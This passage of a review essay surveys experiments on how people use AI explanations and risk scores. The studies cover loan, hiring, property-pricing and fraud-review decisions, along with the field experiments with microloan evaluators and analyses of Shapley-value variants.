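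This accounts for the 10-point gap, but many people with a fixed bonus skipped the explanation too. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026), a position paper without new data, argues that people decide whether to seek information by considering whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel and whether it will improve their understanding. Someone who trusts the AI may expect an explanation to make no difference to her decision. Chan's risk ratings may have encouraged this, because a choice between a 10% and a 90% chance of default seems to need little further thought. People might be more curious about explanations for borderline applications.

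The participants were also not loan officers, and a dollar is a small bonus. Bank employees may have much more money at stake, but they have training, supervisors and legal duties too, so the gap could be larger or smaller in a bank.

### Overriding the AI for fairness

Some participants learned from the explanation that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk. This made them 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally by approving both loans. Altiorem also reports a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. So roughly three in four people still followed the AI after learning that it had penalised a borrower for her race or gender.

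Participants seem to have overridden the AI because they considered its advice unfair, even though following it would have been better for repayment. They were not correcting a prediction error, since the explanation showed how the AI had reached its rating, not that the rating was wrong. Chan describes the AI's recommendation as profit-maximising, and the effect remained after controlling for how accurate participants thought the AI was. Many of these decisions would appear as mistakes in a count of selective overrides, which depends only on whether the model's prediction was wrong.

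A lender should still want to know whether a model uses race or gender, since the law forbids it to discriminate by either, however well they predict default. But approving both loans is a crude remedy, because the borrower's finances might have put her in the high-risk group anyway, and a SHAP chart doesn't show whether they would have. A loan officer who saw such an explanation would do better to set the score aside and ask for a new one from a model without those inputs.

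Participants disapproved of this avoidance in others. In another part of the experiment, they could pay one cent for each dollar they removed from someone else's bonus. They took 13.3% of the earnings of people on the repayment bonus who had accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered. A lender could use this disapproval by recording whether reviewers open the explanation, though Chan did not test that.

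### The missing half of a private fact

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between fairness and profit. The design appears in *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), which planned for 1,000 participants. Each had to predict whether a past loan applicant had repaid, and earned a bonus for being right. The AI had labelled the applicant high risk, and the file showed a two-year gap in employment. The experiment then went as follows:

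1. Participants said how much they would pay for a one-line explanation naming the main reason for the AI's label. The pricing method made it in their interest to give their true valuation.
2. They received a free private note saying that the applicant had spent the two years on an accredited training course and had not been fired.
3. They said again how much they would pay for the explanation.

The note should have made the explanation more valuable. The AI was trained on data in which a gap usually meant that someone had lost a job. If the gap was the main reason for the label, the AI was wrong about this applicant, and the participant should discount its warning. If the main reason was something else, such as heavy debt, the note hardly mattered and the warning still applied. Without the explanation, she couldn't tell what the main reason was.

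A hypothetical example shows how much an explanation can help. Suppose the high-risk label normally means an 80% chance of default, but only a 20% chance when the main reason for it is a gap that turns out to be harmless, which happens half the time. Before reading the note, a participant would predict default regardless of the explanation, so buying it could not raise her bonus. After reading the note, she would put the chance of default at 50% and could only guess without the explanation. With it, she would know whether the chance was 20% or 80%, and could expect to be right 80% of the time.

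After participants read the note, the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%, the opposite of what this reasoning implies. It rose only among those whom Chan had taken through the two cases in a short tutorial, by 23.7%. Everyone saw the note second, so a general loss of interest could explain part of the fall, but not why the tutorial reversed it. The tutorial may, however, have hinted that Chan expected higher bids.

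Perhaps people felt that the note had already answered their question about the gap. A loan officer who learns from a phone call that an applicant was studying during the gap might feel the same and not check whether it had affected the score. Guo and colleagues' theorem does not rule out that explanations help people who can combine them with their own knowledge, but this experiment suggests that those people may not realise they could benefit. Lenders could probably fix this fairly easily by training staff with a couple of worked cases, or by showing the explanation automatically whenever a reviewer records a new fact about an applicant.

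### Skimming what is on the screen

Showing people an explanation doesn't ensure that they read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most also saw which facts had influenced the AI, shown as highlighted data, a bar chart or text. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on this step.

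For one student, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who were shown it did not follow it. This figure exaggerates how little people read, since some may have noticed the instruction and thought it was a mistake. The student was also the easiest case in the set, and the AI had agreed with every participant's first choice.

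People generally spent about 46% less time on the final choice when the AI agreed with them. This is a sensible way to save effort, and accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions. But it also means that people pay less attention to an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake. A reviewer who already thinks the applicant looks risky would agree with the scorecard containing two false missed payments, so no disagreement would prompt her to look further.

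Reading the explanation can also take attention away from the case. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which people judged an AI's advice on shift plans. When an explanation was available, they looked at it and looked less at the plan itself. Explanations did not significantly change how likely they were to accept the advice, although several participants said that explanations made them more willing to act on it. If loan reviewers divide their attention in the same way, an attribution could leave them with less time for the documents that might reveal a false entry.

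### How explanations change beliefs about borrowers

People who do read explanations may start to judge borrowers differently. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested this with 607 members of the public, who played the investor in an investment game. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study. In each round, the investor has 10 units of money and decides whether to give them to a borrower. If she keeps them, both players end up with 10. If she invests, the borrower has 30 and can give up 10, which the researchers double so that she receives 20. If he keeps all 30, she gets nothing.

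Participants saw ten facts about each borrower, including scores for competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. They judged ten borrowers without help, then 20 more with an AI's predictions, then the first ten again without the AI. During the middle stage, about half of the participants also saw LIME explanations, with a green or red bar for each fact. Participants learned how their investments had turned out only at the end. In a supplement, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz report that the AI's predictions were correct for about 70% of these borrowers.

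The researchers estimated how much weight participants gave each trait when deciding whether to invest. While the bars were on the screen, the weight on competitiveness more than tripled and the weight on patience almost doubled. The bars showed these two traits as the most important. Agreeableness had mattered most to participants at the start, but its weight fell by 45% while the bars showed that it hardly affected the AI's prediction.

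When participants no longer saw the explanation bars, they kept much of the extra weight they had given to competitiveness and patience, but agreeableness returned to roughly its original importance. The lessons that lasted matched what participants had suspected from the start, that competitive people were less likely to repay and patient people more likely. The lesson about agreeableness had contradicted their initial belief. People who had seen only predictions showed no significant lasting change.

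| Decisions that earned the investor the most | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The explanations made people's decisions worse, and the effect lasted. Most of the harm came from decisions about very competitive borrowers whom the AI expected to repay. People who saw explanations refused to invest in 46.5% of these cases, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction. Their suspicion was misplaced, because the most competitive borrowers repaid almost as often as the others (77% compared with 80%).

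Participants may have counted competitiveness twice. The AI had already factored it in and still predicted repayment because other traits outweighed it, but participants who saw the long red bar may have marked the borrower down again. A loan reviewer could make the same mistake with an applicant whom the model approves despite a missed payment.

This is the reverse of overreliance. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, explanations led people to abandon correct decisions when the AI was wrong, whereas in the investment game they led people to reject correct advice from the AI. Explanations can evidently make people rely more or less on a model without helping them tell its good predictions from its bad ones.

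The loss of accuracy depends partly on how the game worked. Well over three quarters of borrowers repaid, so investing every time would have done better than either the participants or the AI. Anything that made people more cautious was therefore likely to lower their scores. In real lending, one default can cost as much as the lender earns from many good loans, so extra caution might do less harm or even help.

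### The same bias among property experts

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz ran a second study to test whether experience protects people from learning the wrong lesson. The participants were 153 professionals from the German real-estate industry, with an average of almost 14 years' experience. They estimated asking prices per square metre for apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. The apartments differed only in city, whether they had a balcony and how many people in the district voted for the Green party.

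The experts first estimated how many euros each of three features added to or took off an apartment's price. They then priced eight apartments. One group had no help, another saw an AI's predictions, and a third saw the predictions with SHAP values in euros. Afterwards, all the experts estimated the effects of the three features again. Those who had seen SHAP values changed their estimates by an average of €299 per feature, towards the AI's figures, compared with about €165 in each of the other two groups.

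How much the experts changed their beliefs depended on what they already believed. When an expert felt sure of a belief, a SHAP value that supported it had about three times as much influence as one that contradicted it. When an expert was unsure, the direction of the SHAP value made no significant difference. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for one's existing view more readily than evidence against it.

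This reaction may be rational. An expert who knows from years of sales that balconies raise prices has good reason to doubt a model that lowers its estimate when a home has one, just as a loan officer should doubt a model that raises applicants' scores for missed payments. But the same reaction also protects false beliefs. If a loan officer wrongly thinks that people who move house often are bad risks, an attribution that counts frequent moves against an applicant will strengthen her belief, while one that gives them no importance may barely weaken it.

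The experts also applied what they had learned from the explanations to a city where it did not hold. The SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne had linked Green voters with higher prices. The experts' last task was to price an apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany that the AI had never covered and that has a very different housing market.

| Average estimate per square metre in Chemnitz | Few Green voters | Many Green voters |
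|---|---|---|
| No help earlier | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions earlier | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and SHAP values earlier | €3,140 | €6,092 |

Experts who had seen the SHAP values treated the Green vote as far more important than those who had not. Their estimates were not significantly less accurate, so the study shows that the belief spread but not that it did harm. The equivalent in lending would be an underwriter who learns from explanations of credit card decisions and then applies the same ideas to small-business loans.

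Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz worry most about protected characteristics. They imagine a recruiter who already thinks women are less productive and occasionally sees an explanation that counts being female against a candidate. The recruiter would feel vindicated and might apply the belief to other jobs. They did not test this, but their results make it plausible. In a rental experiment, Wang, Liang and Yin also found that unfair decisions continued after people stopped seeing explanations.

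In both studies, participants were not told how their decisions had turned out, and feedback might have corrected some of these beliefs. Loan officers do get feedback, but it comes late and never covers the applicants they turn down.

### Private knowledge and the AI's reasoning

Reviewers are most valuable when they know something the model doesn't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested how well people use such knowledge when they can read an AI's reasons. The AI was a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the task was hiring rather than lending. The 752 participants decided whether to hire fictional candidates, and the researchers used a fixed formula to determine the right answers.

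In the first 20 cases, participants and the AI both had information on the candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this score. Participants always made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, which came with no reasoning, one paragraph of reasoning, or several paragraphs.

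| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same facts | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when they knew more than it did | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the private score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People in every group relied less on the AI once they had information it lacked, but those who could read its reasoning adjusted less and gained less from their private score. "Crowds out" is a strong term for this, because even the group with extensive reasoning kept more than four fifths of the gain. Part of the difference comes from the first 20 cases, where agreeing with the AI was usually right and the reasoning made people slightly more accurate, which left them less room to improve.

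The researchers also had the model rewrite its original working. For the extensive version, they told it to give three reasons supporting its final decision. For the brief version, they told it to keep one line of reasoning and end with a clear verdict. This probably removed any uncertainty or opposing reasons, so the experiment mainly tested a confident, one-sided argument. Reasoning that kept the uncertainty might have had a weaker effect.

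In the FCA's experiment, the explanation named the entry that participants knew to be false, but in the hiring task, the AI's reasons covered only education and experience, so they didn't remind participants of the personality score. An attribution has the same limitation. It can lead a reviewer to compare what she knows with an input that the model used, but it won't remind her of something she knows that isn't among the inputs, such as that the applicant starts a better job next month.

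## Field experiments with working loan evaluators

The strongest evidence that explanations can help comes from professional loan evaluators. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. When evaluators had both a lot of data about each applicant and an explanation of the AI's decision, significantly fewer loans defaulted than when the AI decided alone. When they had only one of the two, they did not improve on the AI's performance.

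### Twelve facts or seventy

Lu and Zhang varied how much information the evaluators had, whether they worked with the AI and whether they could see its explanations. *Better together* (2025), an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Lu's university, describes the conditions. Evaluators with limited information saw 12 standard facts, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. Those with rich information saw about 60 more, including purchases of alcohol and tobacco, spending on online gaming cards, phone use, and how often the applicant went to places such as malls and hospitals.

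The design drew on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. Lu and Zhang expected evaluators to think more analytically when the task was demanding and when they had a good example to follow. The extra data made the task demanding, and the AI's explanation served as the example.

| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Evaluators, before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
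| Evaluators with rich information | 10.6% |
| AI alone with rich information | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with rich information, the AI and its explanations | 3.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the AI, whose loans defaulted about half as often as those of evaluators who saw the same data. Adding evaluators and explanations prevented another 21 defaults per 1,000 loans. The 12.8% figure is harder to compare with the others because it predates the AI, and the applicants or the economy may have changed.

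To isolate the effect of explanations, we would need the default rate for evaluators who had rich information and the AI's recommendation but not its reasons. The school's article doesn't give that figure, but Lu and Zhang report that these evaluators did not improve on the AI. Explanations therefore seem to account for much of the gap between 5.2% and 3.1%. Some of that gap might have appeared without them, since a real improvement can be too small to reach statistical significance.

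With limited information, the default rate was about 2.5 percentage points lower when evaluators had the AI and its explanations than when they worked alone. This difference may not be due to the explanations, because the evaluators also received the AI's recommendations, and evaluators with the AI did no better than the AI alone.

Neither the article nor the paper's abstract gives the number of loans. A simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 700 loans in each for the difference between 5.2% and 3.1% to be statistically significant, so the experiment probably covered at least that many.

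### How an explanation could prompt a second look

Lu and Zhang attribute the result to evaluators' rethinking. They report that evaluators connected newly prominent facts with others they had overlooked, and could use these to correct the AI's mistakes.

In an invented example, suppose the AI recommends rejecting an applicant mainly because he spends most weekdays at a shopping mall. An evaluator who sees this reason might look again at his phone use and purchases, realise that he works there, and approve the loan. She would have had little reason to pick out the mall visits from about 70 facts without the explanation, and nothing else to check if she had seen only the 12 standard facts. This fits Guo and colleagues' theorem, because the explanation only helps her use evidence she already has.

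The evidence for rethinking is weaker than the evidence for the fall in defaults. Lu and Zhang controlled who saw explanations, but they inferred what the evaluators were thinking from a later analysis of the decisions. The evaluators may, for instance, just have spent longer on each file.

Combining rich information with explanations also narrowed the gap between men and women. The AI relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men, so it was gender-biased when it decided alone. According to Lu, the evaluators' rethinking tended to reduce that bias. Goyal and colleagues found the opposite in their online experiment, where explaining a model that used a proxy for gender led people to approve fewer women.

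However, the evaluators may not have recognised gaming as a proxy. *Human–Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the human evaluators at a microlending platform favoured women. If Lu and Zhang's evaluators did too, and the AI favoured men, the two biases could have partly cancelled out without anyone thinking about the gaming data.

Explanations may have helped the evaluators more than they helped most online participants because the evaluators had experience and extra data. In the FCA's experiment, for example, people who learned the algorithm's exact rule became worse at spotting flawed logic. But few lenders have data like this company's, and Lu warns that such data is expensive. Lenders that make explanations optional may also benefit less, because Chan found that people whose bonuses depended on repayment tended to avoid explanations.

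### Overruling the algorithm in the right cases

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, looked more closely at when evaluators overrule an algorithm and whether they are right to. Their field experiment varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators working with the algorithm made better decisions than the evaluators or the algorithm alone, and the journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that this was true in all four conditions.

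Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Showing evaluators the rationale made their overrides more selective and more likely to improve the decision, without making them disagree much more often.

The interview includes no estimate of this effect, but a hypothetical example can illustrate it. Suppose an evaluator works with the earlier model, which gets 50 out of 1,000 files wrong, and overrides 60 decisions whether or not she sees the rationale.

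| Invented example | Errors corrected | Right decisions overturned | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rationale | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| With the rationale | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Her override rate is 6% in both rows, but she worsens the lender's results in the first and improves them in the second.

Wang, Zhang and Lu found that evaluators made better decisions when they noticed what the researchers call algorithm self-contradiction. Lu describes this as a rationale that seems internally inconsistent, or signals that don't seem to fit the case. For example, an algorithm might recommend a loan, giving the applicant's high income as the main reason but listing five recent small loans from other microlenders as a point against him. Someone with that income would rarely need to borrow small sums so often, so the evaluator asks for payslips and discovers that the stated income is false.

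To do this, she only has to notice that two lines of the explanation are unlikely to be true of the same person, which suggests what to check. She doesn't need to understand how the algorithm combines its inputs. Without the explanation, she would have to find the same two facts among everything else in the file.

A mixture of good and bad reasons isn't enough to justify disagreeing with the model, because most applicants have some of each. On the earlier scorecard, the applicant's income counted in her favour and her missed payments counted against her. An evaluator who treated every mixture as a warning would disagree far too often. Wang, Zhang and Lu found that the effect of disagreement was nonlinear, and Lu says that too much of it made decisions worse. This is probably because evaluators override the model on the most suspicious cases first, so each further override is less likely to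 correct an error.

The experiment also casts doubt on the common argument that people and algorithms work well together because they make decisions differently. Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more when their ways of deciding differed from the algorithm's, but this did not make the joint decisions better.

Self-contradiction may partly be a sign that a case is borderline. If strong reasons point in opposite directions, the applicant's score may be close to the cut-off, where a model is more likely to be wrong anyway. A lender could flag those cases without an explanation, by showing how close the score is to the cut-off. An experiment that compared this warning with the full rationale would show how much the rationale adds.

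### One finding or two

The two papers may report the same experiment, which would make them much weaker evidence than two separate experiments. Lu and Zhang co-wrote both papers, which acknowledge the same grant and describe varying the same two features of the evaluators' work. Wang, Zhang and Lu cite the earlier paper, but neither abstract makes clear whether the two share data.

The results also differ. In Lu and Zhang's paper, evaluators improved on the AI only when they had both rich information and explanations, while in the later paper they improved on it in every condition. If both papers describe the same experiment, the difference must come from how the researchers measured or analysed the results, and the claim that evaluators need both is less certain. If the experiments were separate, the second confirms that evaluators can improve on an algorithm but contradicts the claim that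 they need both rich information and explanations to do so.

For now, it is safer to count the papers as one finding from one research group. Wang, Zhang and Lu have published their data files, which may help other researchers settle the question.

### What a default rate leaves out

A default rate covers only the loans a lender makes, so an evaluator can lower it by spotting bad loans, but also by rejecting more people. Suppose an AI approves 600 applicants, and 31 of them would default, a rate of 5.2%. If an evaluator turns down the 100 who look riskiest, 15 of whom would have defaulted, the other 500 loans produce 16 defaults, or 3.2%.

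That is nearly the same improvement as in Lu and Zhang's experiment, but 85 people who would have repaid don't get a loan. The lender might not gain anything either. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an Asian microlender that charges about 18% a year. On one-year loans at that rate, turning away the 85 customers would cost the lender about as much in interest as it saved by avoiding 15 defaults, assuming it recovers nothing from a defaulter. To rule out this kind of improvement, we would need to know what share of applicants each group in the experiment approved.

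Lu's account of the later paper is more reassuring on this point. Lu says working together reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing the number of bad loans, and that overall approval standards did not change. But to count wrongful rejections, researchers have to know or estimate whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

The most direct way to find out how often rejected applicants would default is to lend to a random sample of them, which is expensive. A cheaper way is to compare strict and lenient evaluators. At the microlender that Hu, Huang and colleagues describe, the system assigned applications to evaluators at random, so each evaluator should have received a similar mix. Suppose a strict evaluator approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 default, while a lenient one approves 700 of 1,000 and 42 default. The lenient evaluator's 100 extra loans led to 12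 extra defaults, so the applicants whom only she would approve default about 12% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the lenient evaluator approves everyone the strict one would. It also provides no information about applicants whom both would reject, so it can't show whether an algorithm was right to reject them.

### When loan officers' overrides add value

Other field studies show when it is worth letting people override a model. None of them varied explanations, so they can't show whether explanations would have improved the overrides.

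*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. The lender's AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve each loan, how much to lend, at what interest rate and for how long. A randomly assigned loan officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. For loans approved in 2024, the paper compares the actual profit with an estimate of what the lender would have earned by following the AI's recommendations.

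On average, the officers increased profits, mostly by changing the loan amount. The gains were larger when their notes contained soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to turn into data, such as a business's prospects, a family's willingness to help or the story behind a lawsuit. They were smaller when officers had a conflict of interest. Officers from the borrower's hometown might have been lenient, and those who had approved fewer loans than their colleagues were under pressure to catch up. The officers also did worse during peak hours and around national holidays, probably because they were tired.

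The study reports these effects as fractions of a standard deviation, and one standard deviation was about 6% of the amount lent. In money terms, the effects are small but large enough to matter to a lender.

| Associated with | Change in profit per $100 lent |
|---|---|
| Soft information | +$0.20 to +$0.50 |
| Conflicts of interest and weak monitoring | −$0.60 to −$1.00 |
| Distrust of the AI and fatigue | −$0.20 to −$1.40 |

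In July 2024, the company began explicitly judging officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, soft information added more value and conflicts of interest did less harm, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more harm.

The measure of distrust is questionable because it was based partly on whether an officer asked for hard facts, such as financial records, that the AI had already processed. An officer who asked about the false missed payments on the earlier scorecard would count as distrustful, although she would be right to ask. The study also covers only approved loans, so it can't show whether officers were right to reject applicants the AI had recommended. And the officers may have written more about borrowers who were better risks to begin with, which would make soft information look more valuable than it is.

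*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) avoids that last problem with an experiment on 428 companies that supply goods to other businesses on credit. The companies used a scoring platform whose neural network recommended a credit limit for each customer. (Costello served on the platform's advisory board.) The researchers randomly gave half of the companies a slider that let them raise or lower the limit to reflect their own expertise and private information.

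Companies with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations than companies without it, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more. But the improvement in credit risk came only from private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For private firms on social media, the slider made no detectable difference. Lenders have traditionally regarded all small private firms as hard to assess without a personal relationship, so the result suggests that human judgement becomes less valuable as models gain access to more data.

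Suppliers with the slider took on worse credit risks when they were competing for a customer, but their sales orders also grew more. They may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. Measuring only late payments would have made those decisions look like mistakes.

Machines do have a clear advantage with hard data. At another Chinese small-business lender, Miao Liu (2022) found that a machine-learning model outperformed loan officers, who used fewer facts and gave more weight to the most striking ones. Limiting human discretion can also reduce bias. *Does FinTech reduce human biases?* (2025) examines a Chinese lender that makes loans against cars. The lender first gave officers a credit score as advice and later let an algorithm decide unless an officer overrode it. Officers then made only modest adjustments, and the gap between how much local and non-local borrowers could borrow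 against a car's value narrowed substantially. The gap in defaults did not widen.

To use soft information well, an officer has to know whether the model already has it. The editors' introduction to the special issue summarises three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) in which people predicted demand with an algorithm's help. People tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's using the same weights each time, so they followed the algorithm too closely when they had valuable private information and not closely enough when they didn't.

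Telling people which inputs the algorithm considered reduced this problem. Such a list is much simpler than a feature attribution, and it could remind a loan officer that the model accounts for the applicant's debts but not for her brother's promise to help repay them.

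## Experiments with professional fraud analysts

Researchers can count wrongful rejections more easily in fraud detection than in lending, because the analysts in their experiments review past transactions already known to be fraudulent or genuine.

Two of the three main studies took place at a large online merchant, whose model gives every purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves purchases that score below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts mostly review those in between, where the model is least certain. An analyst looks at the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's device and location, and the card's history. She then approves or declines the purchase, usually within about a minute, or escalates it to a senior colleague who may contact the customer. If she approves a fraud, the merchant has to refund the cardholder and loses the goods.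 If she declines a genuine purchase, the merchant may lose the sale and the customer.

### Three analysts and 1,300 purchases

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three experienced analysts to approve or decline 1,300 purchases, half of them fraudulent. The analysts first worked from the transaction data alone, then with the model's score as well, and finally with the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six inputs with the largest attributions, in red if they made the purchase look more suspicious and in green if less. The attributions came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

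| What analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Genuine purchases declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 31% | 12% | 46 |

With the score, the analysts worked faster, but their accuracy fell to little better than chance. The fall had a p-value of 0.08, which counted as significant only because Jesus and colleagues had set their threshold at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. Explanations seemed to recover between 5.5 and 8.7 percentage points of the lost accuracy, but this improvement was not significant even at the 0.10 threshold. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect differences of 15 points, so they had roughly an even chance of detecting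 a true difference of 7 or 8 points.

The analysts' overall accuracy was low partly because, unusually, half the purchases in the sample were fraudulent. They approved about three quarters of the purchases, which makes sense when most are genuine but misses a lot of fraud in a sample like this.

The analysts' opinions did not predict their results well. They rated TreeInterpreter the most useful of the three methods, but they were least accurate with it. They thought LIME did the least to speed them up, and they were indeed slowest with it. LIME's explanations drew on only 34 of the model's 111 inputs, and one input appeared in 90% of them. Explanations that hardly change from one purchase to the next give analysts little help in telling purchases apart.

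### A more realistic version

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same merchant and the same three analysts. They used new purchases, 15% of them fraudulent, which matches the actual rate among purchases that analysts review. The analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each condition and could now escalate a purchase, as they can at work. The researchers also added two placebos, one that highlighted inputs chosen at random and one that highlighted irrelevant details such as the last two digits of the buyer's internet address.

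The other major change was to measure mistakes in money. The researchers estimated that a genuine $100 purchase is worth $400 to the merchant, including $300 from the customer's future purchases. A wrongly declined customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of never coming back, so the expected loss is $50 + $30 = $80. Approving a $100 fraud costs $300, which covers the refund, the lost goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. The share of possible revenue lost is therefore

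(0.8 × value of genuine purchases declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all genuine purchases)

On these figures, an analyst should decline a purchase once the chance of fraud exceeds 80/380, or about 21%.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 77% | 49% | 5.9% | 79 |
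| Data and score | 8.9% | 82% | 49% | 2.2% | 51 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 82% | 38% | 3.2% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 81% | 41% | 2.8% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83% | 39% | 2.6% | 58 |
| Data, score and random inputs | 9.0% | 83% | 39% | 1.2% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81% | 30% | 1.6% | 62 |

This time the score made analysts more accurate, but it did not significantly reduce the revenue lost. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because an analyst who approved everything would have been right about 85% of the time while catching no fraud. Analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue, although the difference in loss was not statistically significant.

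None of the explanations significantly improved decisions compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down by 16 and 14 seconds, respectively. The researchers added ten minutes to the measured time for every escalation, so extra escalations account for about 6 of the 16 seconds with SHAP. The rest of the slowdown presumably came from reading the explanations. The analysts had already done two stages without explanations, so lack of practice can't explain the slowdown. Fewer escalations likewise account for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score had saved.

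The analysts noticed that something was wrong with the placebos, since they rated the information as much poorer and felt less confident, but their decisions were not measurably worse than with the real explanations. They were probably deciding mainly from the transaction itself. However, the placebos came last, and by then the analysts may have learned to ignore the explanations.

The analysts caught a smaller share of frauds in all five conditions with an explanation than with the score alone, but this could be chance. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the gap between 49% and 38% is about eight frauds, and it would need to be around 16 points to be statistically significant by the usual standard. But the study also can't rule out that explanations made analysts miss more fraud. If they did, the content of the explanations probably wasn't the reason, because the drop was just as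 large with the placebos.

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion drastically different from that of the first study, by Jesus and colleagues, which they say found that explanations significantly improved accuracy. But Jesus and colleagues' own tests found no significant gain from adding explanations to the score. The two studies agree on that point and differ mainly on whether the score itself helped.

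In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for explanations that showed how the highlighted inputs related to past decisions. They also wanted the software to use the explanation to rearrange the screen so they could find the relevant information faster.

### Eight Shapley variants and a control

Both experiments used standard explanation software, so a different kind of attribution might have worked better. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this in 2026 by comparing eight versions of the Shapley value with a control that had no explanation. The versions differ in how they fill in missing inputs. The 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews, an average of about 100 each.

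The cases came from five datasets. Two were about credit, one covering German loan applicants and the other borrowers with home equity lines of credit. The rest covered card fraud, health risks in pregnancy and personal income. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a gradient-boosted tree model on each dataset.

Participants saw the model's score and how it ranked among other cases, and could look through the raw data. The explanation was a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short written reasons, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The layout never changed, and participants didn't know which version they were seeing.

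The researchers reported their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to cases with no explanation, while those for clarity are relative to the average explanation. The statistical model also adjusted for the dataset, the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience.

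| How the software filled in missing inputs | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| With the average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| With any value in the input's range (uniform) | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| From random past cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| From a separate random case for each input (joint-marginal) | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
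| From similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From cases altered to change the prediction (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| From cases with a particular result (filtered conditional) | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved accuracy. Four of the odds ratios are above 1 and four are below, so there is no trend in favour of explanations. No version reliably made people faster either, and filling in zeros made a typical decision take 16% longer.

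Three versions did raise confidence, increasing the odds of a higher rating by about half. The largest odds ratio was 1.58. With that ratio, someone who reports strong confidence in 50% of cases without an explanation would report it in about 61% with one, as her odds would rise from 1:1 to 1.58:1. If she started at 20%, she would rise to about 28%. The same three versions had almost no effect on accuracy, with odds ratios of 1.05, 0.99 and 1.02.

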